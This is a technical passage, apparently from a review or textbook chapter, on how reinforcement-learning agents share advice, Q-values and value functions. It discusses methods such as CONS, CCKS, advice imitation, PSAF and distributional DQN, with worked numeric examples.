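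Following others too often may also hurt a student's learning. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* reports that agents trained on shared data can do worse individually than an agent trained alone, because too little of the data comes from their own choices. In a group of four that picks advisers at random, three out of four actions come from someone else. This might help explain why peer learning brought no gain in HalfCheetah and Ant.

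Learned trust is easier to justify when some peers are unreliable. In one test in Room, Derstroff and colleagues added an adversary that always advised moving away from the goal. Because the only reward comes at the goal, a step away from it earns the same immediate reward as a step toward it, so the students had to judge the advice by the value of the next state. They learned to ignore the adversary and still did better than an agent that learned alone.

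In another test, two learners shared a group with two agents that were not learning, one already trained and one random. The learners soon avoided the random agent and mostly followed the trained one, then switched when another agent outperformed it.

These peers don't share an environment, so Peer Learning did not test tasks like the hallway, where advice has to account for what a teammate is doing. Advice also has no budget, so the agents in a group of four exchange 12 suggestions at every step.

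### A student that settled on a low-reward teacher

The rule for choosing an adviser can create a preference that nobody intended. In Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, a student in a 10 × 10 grid could learn from five teachers. All had trained to reach the same goal, but with different rewards:

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
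| High reward | 100 | 0.1 |
| Low penalty | 10 | 0.01 |
| Balanced | 10 | 0.1 |
| High penalty | 10 | 1 |
| Conservative | 5 | 0.05 |

The student always picked the teacher with the highest total reward so far. Over 1,250 runs, it chose the conservative teacher 93.16% of the time and the high-reward teacher 1.49% of the time.

Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for consistency over high rewards. They explain that students fail often at first, so teachers with small step penalties build up better totals, get chosen more often and extend their lead. But their explanation doesn't account for why the conservative teacher beat the low-penalty one. A failed 100-step attempt incurs 5 points in penalties under the conservative teacher's rewards but only 1 point under the low-penalty teacher's, which also give twice as many points for reaching the goal. The teachers had also trained from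 different starting positions and with different amounts of exploration, so their rewards may not be the only relevant difference.

The selection rule itself could make the student strongly prefer one teacher. If one teacher has a total of 3 and the others have 0, the student keeps choosing that teacher, even if another would have earned 9. Peer Learning avoids this by sometimes trying other teachers and giving more weight to recent results.

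These teachers were also fixed and fully trained, and each had learned from a different reward, whereas peers usually learn from the same reward and change in ability during training. Mesto and Cruz leave the study of teachers that learn alongside the student to future work. Their result is therefore a reason to be careful about adding up past rewards, but it isn't evidence that peers would prefer cautious advisers.

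In their other experiment, the student could not refuse advice. The goal moved every ten episodes, and the student consulted the teacher trained for the current goal. With some probability, that teacher suggested its worst action instead of its best. The student's average reward was −15.83 with no teacher and 9.23 with a teacher that was always available and always right. When the teacher was available 60% of the time and right 60% of the time, the average fell to 0.45. When both rates were 20%, it was −14.85, almost as low as with no teacher.

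### Advice about what to avoid

Ba and colleagues designed CONS (Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing) for peers that may give poor advice. The teacher sends its best and worst actions, and the student uses them to adjust its own preferences instead of obeying the teacher.

A student uses AdHocTD's visit-count formula to decide whether to ask for advice. Its request includes its observation, how often it has seen that observation, and its highest Q-value there. A teammate replies if it has seen the observation more often or has a higher top Q-value, so one that overestimates its Q-values can qualify as a teacher even if it has seen the observation less often.

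The reply gives the teacher's best and worst actions, the probability its policy assigns to each, and a rating that Ba and colleagues call prestige. Prestige is √n times the teacher's confidence, where n is its visit count. Confidence is 0 if the teacher rates all actions equally and 1 if it is certain of one.

The student moves its own action probabilities part of the way toward the teacher's. It raises the probability of an action the teacher recommends and lowers that of one the teacher warns against. If several teachers reply, those with more prestige have more influence. Warnings count for more early in training, when most of what agents know is which actions fail. In the gold-mining task, sharing starts at episode 5,000 with all the weight on warnings. Warnings and recommendations have equal weight by episode 10,000, and warnings have a quarter of the weight by episode 20,000.

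For example, say a student at episode 10,000 gives each of four directions a probability of 0.25. Its only teacher recommends "right" with a probability of 0.6 and warns against "down", which it gives 0.05. If the student moves halfway toward the teacher's values, it makes these changes:

- right: 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.25) = 0.34
- down: 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.25) = 0.20

After CONS rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, they are still nearly equal, at 27% for "right" and 24% for "down", so the student's confidence is only about 0.03. The student takes its best action with that probability, and otherwise drops the least promising action and chooses among the rest. It moves right about 37% of the time and never moves down. In a case like this, the advice helps mostly by ruling out a bad action.

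In the gold-mining task with six agents, CONS needed half as many episodes to match AdHocTD and independent Q-learning, in which agents learn without sharing anything. It then overtook both. Its lead was larger in a harder version with three agents. It also used about a third as many requests as AdHocTD. In a task where four agents had to gather apples and keep a river clean, AdHocTD's performance dropped midway through training as agents kept switching between the two jobs. CONS did better with 8% as many requests.

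Sharing only warnings worked better than sharing only recommendations, and sharing both worked best. The advantage of warnings is a little surprising in this task, because a beginner that has left the gold mine too early may well rate "stay" as its worst action there, and its warning would then steer teammates away from the gold. Ba and colleagues tested this only in the six-agent version, and the result may not hold in tasks where beginners misjudge what to avoid.

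Caution also takes time, because CONS keeps exploring after the student has received good advice. Ba and colleagues say that strictly following advice would therefore be better when the best strategy is obvious. They consider the method suitable only for discrete tasks because it relies on visit counts.

### Checking whether the adviser's situation is similar

CCKS, which Zu and colleagues published in June 2026, tries to measure how closely an adviser's situation matches the student's. Each agent uses a small neural network to turn its local observation into a consensus vector, a list of numbers meant to describe the overall state of the game. Contrastive learning trains the network to give similar outputs for different agents' views of the same situation.

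A student broadcasts its observation, its consensus vector, its highest and lowest Q-values, and the entropy of its Q-values. Entropy is high when the actions look equally good and low when one stands out. A teammate replies only if it meets three conditions:

1. It has seen the observation at least once.
2. Its Q-values for that observation have no more entropy than the student's.
3. Its value estimate for the observation lies between the student's lowest and highest Q-values.

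The last condition can exclude wild estimates, but it can also exclude a teammate that has learned much more than the student. In the hallway, if A's Q-values for cell 12 are both 0, the range contains only 0, so B can't reply with an estimate of 0.6. A neural network's estimates are rarely identical, but early in training the range may be almost as narrow.

Each teacher t that replies sends the probability of every action under its policy, along with its consensus vector. The student calculates

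E_t = −(distance between the two consensus vectors) × (entropy of the teacher's Q-values)

and turns these numbers into weights that sum to 1, in proportion to exp(E_t). If B's distance is 0.5 and its entropy 0.4, then E = −0.2. If C's distance is 2 and its entropy 1, then E = −2. B gets 86% of the weight and C gets 14%. Because the formula multiplies the two measures, a teacher can get the highest possible weight by doing well on just one. A teacher with no entropy would get it even if its situation were completely different from the student's.

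The student then scores each action by taking its weighted average probability and subtracting the mean over all actions. If B gives "left", "right" and "stay" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and C gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the scores are 0.28, −0.12 and −0.16.

CCKS uses these scores in two ways. First, if the student picks one of the K lowest-scored actions, it has to draw again, which Zu and colleagues call "think twice before you leap". Suppose K = 1 and "stay" has the lowest score. A student that would otherwise choose "stay" 30% of the time now does so only if it draws it twice in a row, which happens 9% of the time.

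CCKS also adds a fraction of the chosen action's score to the reward, a technique known as reward shaping:

r_new = r + τ · S(a)

Here τ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the temperature in Peer Learning. If τ is 0.1, going left earns an extra 0.028. The bonus makes bad advice riskier because it affects the student's Q-values directly. With ordinary advice, a mistake changes what the student experiences, but the student still learns from the true reward. *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which also rewards students for taking advised actions, notes that such a bonus has to decay at a suitable speed to avoid biasing the policy.

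Zu and colleagues tested CCKS in StarCraft II combat and simulated football against independent Q-learning, AdHocTD, CONS and I2Q, in which each agent learns as if its teammates would respond ideally. Over five runs with different random seeds, CCKS learned faster and did best overall in both games. In StarCraft, its lead was already large early in training. In football, it scored more and finished episodes sooner. They report the results only as learning curves, and the improvement varied in size between scenarios. They attribute AdHocTD's weaker results to too much imitation, and CONS's to sharing too little about each situation.

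The comparison may be unfair to AdHocTD and CONS, because both depend on visit counts. In StarCraft, observations include continuous measurements such as distances, so exact repeats should be rare. CCKS also requires a teacher to have seen an observation before, but it needs only one visit and doesn't weight advice by the count.

Zu and colleagues also removed the parts of CCKS one at a time on one StarCraft map, and every removal reduced the win rate. Removing the scores or the second draw also made results more erratic. Removing knowledge sharing lowered the win rate only slightly, even though it left the student with no advice to score. Students in CCKS also use their consensus vector as an extra input when they choose actions, so some of the improvement may come from that instead of from advice.

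Performance also depends on K, the number of actions that trigger a second draw. In football, a small K made learning slow and unreliable, while a large K sped it up at first but led to worse final play, probably because the students explored too little. CCKS also needs extra computation to train the consensus network, and its messages get longer as the number of actions grows, since teachers send a probability for each one.

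### Imitating advice after the budget runs out

A student can get more from a limited advice budget by using each piece of advice more than once. If it learns with a table, it can store the advised action for each state and repeat it on the next visit. A student that uses a deep network rarely encounters exactly the same state twice, so it needs a way to recognize when old advice applies to a new state.

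In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) gave the student a second network that learns to predict the teacher's advice. The student follows the teacher for the first 10,000 steps, which uses up its advice budget, and trains this network on the advice it received. After that, the network can suggest what the teacher would probably have advised.

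The network uses dropout, which switches off a random part of it on each run, so that the student can detect unfamiliar states. The student runs the network 100 times on the same state. If the outputs vary little, the state is probably similar to one in which the teacher gave advice, and the student can use the prediction. It does so in only half of the episodes, and only in place of an exploratory move. The student therefore still takes the actions it considers best, and can discover that they are wrong.

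The experiments used three Atari games, a trained teacher and three runs per condition. The 10,000 advised steps were about 0.3% of the student's training. The table shows the area under the learning curve, in hundreds, and how often students used imitated advice.

| Game | No advice | Advice used once | Advice reused | Times reused | Matched the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 571 | 616 | 783 | 67,198 | 54% |
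| Freeway | 15.7 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 104,770 | 85% |
| Pong | −16.2 | −8.8 | −1.4 | 72,581 | 68% |

Students reused advice about seven to ten times as often as they received it. In Pong, this raised the final score from 6.7 to 13.4. The benefit was smallest in Freeway, where the imitation was most accurate, probably because the original advice had already produced most of the possible gain. In Enduro, reuse helped even though the imitation network matched the teacher only 54% of the time. An imitated action replaces an exploratory one, so it can be useful without being very accurate.

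In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) expected students to do better if they asked for advice only when uncertain, instead of using up their advice budget at the start. In five Atari games, this approach did not outperform an improved version of İlhan and colleagues' method.

### Sending the reason with the action

A student that only imitates must infer which features of a state made the advice appropriate. In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022) had the teacher send this information. The teacher trains a neural network on the task, then converts its policy into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Its advice includes the action and the tests that led to it.

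In one task, an engineer clears rubble so that a medic can reach injured people. An explanation might be "there is rubble in this room, so clear it". The student adds each explanation to its own tree, gradually rebuilding part of the teacher's. It can then follow the same advice in another room with rubble, even if everything the explanation doesn't mention is different. The student relies on this tree less as training goes on, so that its own policy can eventually surpass the teacher's.

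Explanations helped students learn faster in Pac-Man and the rescue task, but brought only a slight improvement in robot soccer. Ten pieces of advice made a large difference in Pac-Man, but every game started from the same position, so the same advice was useful repeatedly. In the harder rescue task, with 14 rooms, students with explanations reached the teacher's level in about 6,000 episodes, while a method that trained the teacher by reinforcement learning took nearly 12,000. That method took about 100 times as long to run, so the researchers ran it only once.

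Students can also use explanations to decide when to ignore advice. In another test, the teacher had trained in rooms without rubble, but the student's rooms contained some. The student ignored advice when it saw rubble that the explanation did not mention. Students that did this learned the best strategy within 10,000 episodes. Students that started from scratch, or from a copy of the teacher's network, did not do so consistently.

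In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), students learned faster when an expert explained an action by naming the relevant facts about the state than when the expert named only the action.

In both cases, the teacher already knew the task. A peer's decision tree would change as the peer learned, so its student could end up with old and new explanations that contradict each other. The student would need a way to remove the old ones, which Guo and colleagues' method doesn't provide.

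### Looking up advice from similar states

A student can also store the advice itself and look it up when it reaches a similar state. An earlier version of this method sorted states into only two to four clusters and reused advice within each one, so very different states could get the same advice. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) replaces the clusters with a neural network that summarizes the last 16 states as a vector. The network first learns to predict a trained teacher's actions, so that situations calling for similar actions get similar vectors.

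The student stores this vector with each piece of advice. When no new advice is available, it may retrieve the five closest stored vectors from those very similar to the current one. It then takes the majority of the actions advised for them if actions are discrete, or the average if they are continuous. It uses the result only if the five suggestions agree closely enough, and it reuses advice less often as training continues.

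Exact matching almost never found stored advice to reuse in the four control tasks. In Cart-Pole, it found advice 18 times, compared with about 6,000 for clustering and 28,000 for the new method. In the task with a four-legged robot, it found none. The new method reused advice slightly less than clustering did in that task, but students using it still learned faster early on.

Liang and Cruz acknowledge that some of this early gain may come from training the network on the teacher's actions. Students that looked up advice also started with a network that had already learned from the teacher.

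Looking up advice could do harm later in training. In a task where the agent balances a pole with pushes of varying force, rewards rose early and then fell, which Liang and Cruz attribute to averaging unsuitable advice. For example, if three stored suggestions are to push right with a force of 0.4 and two are to push left with the same force, the average is a push of 0.08 to the right, far weaker than any of the suggested pushes. The suggestions could still pass the agreement test, because the average difference between them is 0.48 and the limit is 0.5.

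Accepting advice from less similar states made the problem worse. With the four-legged robot, this gave students more advice to reuse, which helped at first but later kept them from settling on a good policy. The method also did worse when 10% of the original advice was wrong, because it checks whether advice comes from a similar state but not whether the advice is good.

Among peers, stored advice can also go out of date when a teammate changes its behavior, even if the student's own state looks the same. Neither a similarity check nor an accurate imitation of the old advice would reveal the change. The reuse experiments did not test this because their teachers were fixed.

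## What changes when agents share Q-values instead of actions?

A student that stores or imitates old advice can repeat a good action, but its Q-value for that action may still be too low. Once the advice runs out, the student chooses by its Q-values. In *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint*, Zhu, Leung and colleagues (2020) argued that the delay in correcting Q-values matters most in a team, because teammates keep changing their behavior while the student's estimates catch up. In their method, agents send each other Q-values instead of actions.

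### One action compared with one Q-value

Suppose a student is two moves away from a reward of 1. Its discount factor is 0.9, its learning rate is 0.1, and all its Q-values are 0. A teammate advises the right first move, and the student makes it. The move earns no reward and leads to a state whose Q-values are also 0, so the student's estimate for it stays at 0. If the student then makes the right second move and earns the reward, its estimate for that move rises to 0.1. The next time it takes this route, its estimate for the first move rises to 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.009. The student needs 17 trips in total before this estimate passes half the true value of 0.9.

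If the teammate sends its Q-value of 0.9 and the student copies it, the student's estimate is correct at once. The student will then choose the move without further help.

Zhu and colleagues' agents reduced the delay by using eligibility traces, which pass each reward back along the agent's recent route. With their settings, the first success would immediately raise the estimate for the first move to 0.081, still less than a tenth of its true value. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) kept to action advising but let students reuse earlier advice, noting that in noisy environments a student may not master an advised action by performing it once. Reusing advice gives students more practice, but they still have to learn the action's value from their own experience.

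If the teammate is wrong, copying its Q-value is riskier than following its action advice. Suppose the 0.9 is a mistake and every later target is 0. Each update then lowers the estimate by a tenth, first to 0.81, then to 0.73, and so on. If the student values its next-best action at 0.3, it will choose the wrong action 11 times before switching. The error can also spread, because a move that leads into this state now has a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Bad action advice, given once, would lead to one bad move and leave the student's Q-value at 0.

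### How to merge two opinions

A student that receives a Q-value has to combine it with its own. Suppose student A has never tried an action in some state and values it at 0. Agent B has tried it 30 times and values it at 0.9, and agent C has tried it 3 times and values it at 0.3. The table shows four ways for A to merge these estimates.

| Rule | A's new Q-value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (1/n) · Σ Q_j(s, a) | 0.4 |
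| Weighting by expertise | Σ w_j · Q_j(s, a), where the weights sum to 1 | 0.69, if A, C and B have weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 |
| Replacement | Q_j(s, a), from a teammate j that replied | 0.3 from C, or 0.9 from B |
| Most experience | Q_k(s, a), where k has updated this entry most often | 0.9 |

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had two hunters chase a randomly moving prey on a grid, where either hunter could catch the prey alone. Hunters that averaged their whole Q-tables every 10, 50 or 200 steps learned faster than hunters that shared nothing, but they did not end up any better at hunting. Tan also let hunters share a single table or send each other records of successful hunts, and found no conclusive evidence that any of these methods was better than the others. Averaging requires a lot of communication if the tables are large or the agents merge them often, and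 Tan considered it suitable only for agents of the same kind.

Averaging Q-values gives an untested starting value as much weight as one based on long experience. Cunningham and Cao (2012), in *Non-Reciprocating Sharing Methods in Cooperative Q-Learning Environments*, compared averaging with other methods using eight agents that learned to cross the same 8 × 8 maze. Agents that learned alone needed an average of 45.0 steps per episode over 60 episodes. Averaging Q-values after every step reduced this to 37.9, while using the most experienced agent's value for each entry reduced it to 12.4, close to the 12.2 steps needed when all eight agents wrote to one table.

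Cunningham and Cao also studied an agent that can read its teammates' Q-tables, but whose teammates don't merge tables themselves. If this agent averages its value of 0.9 with a teammate's unchanging 0 after every step, the value falls to 0.45, then 0.23, then 0.11. With one such teammate, averaging was worse than learning alone. The agent did better when it estimated its teammates' experience by counting how often each entry in their tables changed. With seven teammates that each learned independently, it needed 29.8 steps with this method and 42.6 with averaging.

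In *Expertness Based Cooperative Q-Learning* (2002), Ahmadabadi and Asadpour had each agent judge how expert its teammates were and weight their Q-values accordingly. According to Cunningham and Cao, this kind of weighting works when agents have had different experiences, but is no better than independent learning when they all start in similar places. A single weight per teammate is also imprecise, since an agent may know one part of a task well and another hardly at all.

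Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, calculated a separate weight for every entry in the table. An agent that has visited a state and action N times since the last merge gets a weight proportional to

(1 − α)^(−N)

where α is the learning rate. If all the visits in the earlier example took place since the last merge and α is 0.1, A, C and B have weights of 4%, 5% and 91%, and the merged value is 0.83. The reasoning is that each visit shrinks the error left over from the agent's old estimate by a factor of 1 − α, so an agent with more visits should have a smaller error. The agents have to send their visit counts along with their Q-values, which doubles the amount of communication.

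Woo and colleagues also worked out how much experience each agent needs to bring every Q-value within a small error ε of the truth. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a startup cost, their upper bound for plain averaging is proportional to

C ÷ (K · μ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ε²)

Here K is the number of agents, and μ is how often an average agent visits the state-action pair that the group visits least. C measures how much the agents differ in what they visit. It is 1 if they all visit each pair equally often, and at most K. With 20 agents, C can be as high as 20, which cancels the benefit of having 20 agents. Weighting the agents' estimates by visits removes C from the formula. In a test where each of 20 agents always took a different action, both rules reached the right values, but plain averaging was much slower because 19 of the 20 estimates it averaged for each action came from agents that had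 never taken it.

De Maeyer, Yarahmadi and Challenger (2025), in *Path Planning through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, used both rules in mazes with changing obstacles. With either rule, the agents beat a single learner and found a route almost as often as a planner with full knowledge of the maze.

In Woo and colleagues' analysis, each agent learns in its own copy of the same task. Tan's hunters and the agents in Cunningham and Cao's maze shared a grid, but they could succeed without coordinating. These results show how to pool estimates of the same quantity, but not whether teammates that depend on each other are estimating the same quantity.

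### Sharing one value at a time

Zhu and colleagues' partaker-sharer advising framework (PSAF) is for teams that learn together from scratch and can't afford to send whole tables. The "partaker" is the student and the "sharer" is the teacher. An exchange works as follows:

1. The student decides whether to ask, using AdHocTD's formula, so it asks less often in states it has visited more. If it asks, it broadcasts its state and the number of times it has updated its Q-value for each action there.
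2. Each teammate with some sharing budget left finds its own best action for that state. It compares the number of times it has updated that action's Q-value with the student's number.
3. If the teammate has enough of a lead, it sends the action, its Q-value and its confidence in that value. This costs one unit of its sharing budget.
4. The student replaces its own Q-value for that action with the one it received. If several teammates send values for the same action, it picks one at random. It then takes the action with the highest Q-value in its updated table and pays one unit of its asking budget.

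The teammate shares its value if

m_teacher × g ÷ (g + 1) > m_student

where each m is an agent's number of updates, and g is the state importance, the gap between the teammate's highest and lowest Q-values. If g is 1, a teammate with 20 updates counts as having 10, so it shares with a student that has 9 or fewer. If g is 0.25, the same 20 updates count as only 4. A teammate therefore needs a larger lead in states where the choice of action seems to matter less.

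Unlike AdHocTD, this rule compares the two agents' experience, which prevents exchanges between agents that know equally little. The filter is weak when the student has never tried the action, because any teammate with a single update and a gap above zero qualifies. An attacker that has scored with its only shot, as in the earlier soccer example, could still tell a beginner about shooting. But it would send a Q-value of only 0.1, which hints at how little experience is behind it, while the advice "shoot" would not. If the beginner shot and the goalkeeper caught the ball, the beginner's estimate would fall to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.01, and it would try something else next time.

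Sending only the highest Q-value keeps the message short and shows the student which action the teacher prefers. That value is also likely to be one of the teacher's better-tested estimates, since an ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it rates highest. But the message can't correct a student that overrates a different action. If the student wrongly values "left" at 0.95 and receives a value of 0.9 for "right", it still goes left.

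### Results in three tasks

Zhu and colleagues compared PSAF with AdHocTD and with agents that shared nothing. They also tested AdHocTD-Q, in which agents ask and answer exactly as in AdHocTD but send their highest Q-value instead of an action. AdHocTD-Q therefore differs from AdHocTD only in what the teacher sends, and from PSAF in how the teacher decides whether to send it, which lets the study examine the two differences separately.

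In Predator-Prey, four learners had to surround a prey on a grid. The prey moved away from them 80% of the time and at random otherwise. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, with 100 repetitions. The soccer task was the one da Silva, Glatt and Costa had used for AdHocTD, but with 10,000 training episodes. In Spread, two agents on a 6 × 6 grid had 20 steps to cover two landmarks. They received a reward of 1 for covering both, 0 for one and −1 for neither. Training lasted 50,000 episodes, with 1,000 repetitions.

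Each agent had equal budgets for asking and sharing. The table shows the results with different budgets.

| Task | Budget | AdHocTD-Q compared with AdHocTD | PSAF compared with AdHocTD-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | Unlimited | Faster captures | Slightly faster at first, then similar |
| Predator-Prey | 2,500 | Faster captures | Faster |
| Predator-Prey | 1,800 | Faster captures | Faster |
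| Soccer | Unlimited | More goals | Similar number of goals by the end, but slower to score |
| Soccer | 150 or 50 | Both about as slow to score as without sharing | More goals, and faster to score |
| Spread | Unlimited | Much higher reward | Higher reward |
| Spread | 3,000 | Slightly higher reward | Higher reward |
| Spread | 1,500 | Both worse than without sharing | Higher reward |

When communication was unlimited, sending Q-values beat sending actions in all three tasks. AdHocTD and AdHocTD-Q use the same rules for asking and answering, so this is good evidence that the content of the messages caused the improvement. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the Predator-Prey settings for AdHocTD and reused them for the other methods, so those settings didn't favor sharing Q-values.

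Sending Q-values was not enough when budgets were small. In Predator-Prey with a budget of 2,500, AdHocTD-Q ran out after about 2,000 episodes and AdHocTD after about 6,000. In soccer with a budget of 150, both ran out before episode 2,000 because they had spent much of their budget early, when teammates had little to teach. In Spread with a budget of 1,500, agents using either method did worse than agents that never communicated.

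PSAF rationed its messages better. Even with an unlimited budget, each agent shared only about 2,000 Q-values in Predator-Prey, 125 in soccer (one message per attacker every 80 episodes) and 2,500 in Spread. When its budget ran out early, as it did in Spread with a budget of 1,500, PSAF lost some of its advantage but still did better than the other methods.

The study did not include a version of PSAF that sends actions, so it can't show whether PSAF's lead with small budgets comes from sending Q-values or from its stricter rule for answering, which might have helped action advice just as much. The Predator-Prey scores come from training episodes in which agents were still exchanging messages, so they partly measure the effect of that help. In soccer and Spread, the agents were tested without sharing.

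### Why the shared values helped

To see what happened inside the agents, Zhu and colleagues examined a smaller Predator-Prey task with two predators. They picked one typical run and two states from which the predators could catch the prey if they moved correctly.

In one state, the right move was up. With AdHocTD, the teammate advised going up seven times while the student's Q-value for that action gradually rose. With PSAF, the teammate sent its Q-value once. After the student's next update, going up was its highest-valued action, and the student needed no more help.

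In the other state, going up or right was better, but the teammate favored left at first. With AdHocTD, the teammate mostly advised left early on and then advised up twice, after which the student's value for going up began to rise. With PSAF, the teammate sent four Q-values, some of them misleading, and the student still learned which way to go. These two states come from a single run, so they can only illustrate the process.

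The records of who taught whom provide broader evidence, though again each comes from a single run. Under PSAF, most exchanges in Predator-Prey were about actions that the student had rarely tried and the teacher had tried many times. Under AdHocTD and AdHocTD-Q, teachers often sent messages about actions the student already knew well. In soccer, teachers under all three methods tended to have much more experience with the action than their students. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may be why AdHocTD-Q matched PSAF in soccer when the budget was unlimited.

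They expect sharing to be less useful when rewards are random or when the Q-values in some states change drastically during training. A bad shared value then takes longer to correct, because the student's own evidence is noisy or the correct value keeps changing.

### What a borrowed Q-value assumes

Actions are easier to share than Q-values because Q-values depend on each agent's reward scale and discount factor. Suppose a teammate earns 100 for reaching the goal and the student earns 1. They would still agree on the best move, so the student could follow the teammate's advice. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the teammate's Q-value for a move two steps from the goal would be 90, while the student's would be 0.9. If the move turned out to be worthless, a student with a learning rate of 0.1 would need 50 updates to bring the teammate's value below 0.5, compared with six for its own. Different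 discount factors cause a similar problem. A reward of 1 on the tenth step is worth 0.39 now with a discount factor of 0.9, but 0.91 with a factor of 0.99.

The agents' environments also have to match. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (2022) shows that when agents learn in different environments and average their Q-values, the averages approach the correct values for an imaginary environment that blends the real ones. If a door is always open for one agent and always locked for another, the blended environment has a door that opens half the time, and the resulting Q-values may suit neither agent.

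One precaution is to share only with similar agents. In *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025), agents first tell nearby teammates their goals, then merge neural-network weights only with those that have the same goal. Each agent limits its teammates' influence by moving its weights only a small part of the way toward their average.

Zhu and colleagues make stronger assumptions. Their agents receive the same reward, can work out one another's observations, and are interchangeable, meaning they have the same optimal policy and correct Q-values.

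### When teammates should do different things

Interchangeable agents can still do different jobs if each agent's job depends on the state it observes. In Spread, each agent observes its partner's relative position. The same table can therefore send an agent to the left landmark when its partner is closer to the right one, and to the right landmark when the positions are reversed. But two agents in the same cell observe the same thing, so if they had identical tables and always took their best action, they would move together and never cover both landmarks.

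In the hallway, agents observe only their own positions, so the problem is much more common. Suppose A has been going left and B right. When B is in cell 15, two moves from the right-hand end, its Q-value for going right is 0.9, which is correct as long as A is waiting at the left. Then A enters cell 15 and asks for help. B has far more experience of the cell, so PSAF's rule allows it to share. A copies the 0.9 and goes right, both agents end up on the same side, and they earn nothing.

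If A had received the action "right" instead, its own Q-value would still be close to 0, and it could turn back once the advice stopped. With the copied value, A keeps preferring right until repeated failures lower its estimate. B's estimates also get worse. If B reaches the right-hand end and the episode ends without a reward, its Q-value for the last move falls from 1 to 0.9, even though B acted as it always had. After seven such failures, it is below 0.5.

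B's Q-value of 0.9 was based on A going left in the hallway, so A made it inaccurate by copying it. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) describes a similar problem that arises when teams reuse policies from earlier tasks.

None of Zhu and colleagues' tasks required fixed, separate roles, so PSAF's results don't show how much harm this would do in practice. The closest evidence comes from the river-cleaning task that Ba and colleagues used, in which agents using AdHocTD kept switching between jobs. Independent learners did the same, but their performance dropped less. A method in which agents trained on one another's recorded experience failed completely. Ba and colleagues also say that PSAF is not robust to poor advice, but they did not test it.

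Adding each agent's role to its state would prevent the mistake in the hallway, because "A in cell 15" and "B in cell 15" would have separate entries in the table. But B would then have no experience of the state "A in cell 15", so it would have no value to share for that state.

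## How is a value function distilled from one student to another?

Zhu and colleagues' agents could copy individual Q-values because they stored them in a table, where changing one entry doesn't affect the others. When B sends A its value of 0.9 for going right from cell 12, A overwrites one number. A neural network has no separate entry to overwrite, so A has to train the network until its output for that move is close to 0.9, which also shifts its other Q-values.

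A could copy all of B's weights, but it would lose what it had learned itself, and the two networks would need the same design. Averaging the weights can also fail. Suppose each network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. If A's weights are 1 and 1 and B's are −1 and −1, both networks turn an input of 1 into a Q-value of 1. The averaged weights are 0 and 0, which give a Q-value of 0. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *FedQHD* that averaging the weights of ordinary value networks does not average their value functions, even if the networks have the same design.

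To distill a value function, the agents pick a sample of states, the teacher computes its outputs for those states, and the student trains until its own outputs are similar. Because the student matches only outputs, the two networks can have different designs, but the agents have to decide what kind of output to match.

### Why raw Q-values make poor targets

Xue and colleagues, who developed the best-known method for distilling values between untrained peers, rejected the obvious approach of training the student to reduce the squared difference between its Q-values and the teacher's, because Q-values are unbounded and can be very unstable.

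Without a bound, the strength of the training signal depends on the size of the rewards. If the teacher's value is 1.1 and the student's is 1.0, the slope of the squared error is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the values are 110 and 100, the slope is 20. The student is about 9% too low in both cases, but the second error changes its weights a hundred times as much, so a learning rate that suits one task can be far too high for another.

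The size of Q-values can also change within a single task. In the balancing task CartPole, each step earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an attempt that lasts 20 steps has a return of 18, while one that lasts 200 steps has a return of 87. A peer's Q-value for the same starting position may therefore rise from 18 to 87 as the peer learns, and a student that matched the early value would be left with one that is now far too low.

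Another option is to turn the Q-values into probabilities first, using a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q). But two actions worth 1.0 and 1.1 get probabilities of 48% and 52%, while for actions worth 100 and 110, the better one gets 99.995%. The student would learn almost nothing about which action is better in the first pair, and would treat the better action in the second pair as a certain choice.

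Dividing the Q-values by a temperature can correct this. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) does so with a trained teacher, whose Q-values no longer change. A temperature of 0.1 gives the better action in the first pair a probability of 73%, but the second pair needs a temperature of 10 for the same result. A learning peer's Q-values can pass through both ranges during training, so no single temperature would work throughout.

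A softmax over actions also loses the absolute level of the values. Actions worth 51.0 and 51.1 get the same probabilities as actions worth 1.0 and 1.1. The student learns which action the teacher prefers but not what that action is worth, so this method distills a policy rather than a value function.

### Predicting a distribution instead of a number

Xue and colleagues used categorical DQN because its output is bounded. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) had developed it for single agents in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. A deep Q-network (DQN) is the standard form of Q-learning with a neural network. The categorical version predicts a return distribution, which gives the probabilities of different totals of future reward, whereas a Q-value gives only their mean.

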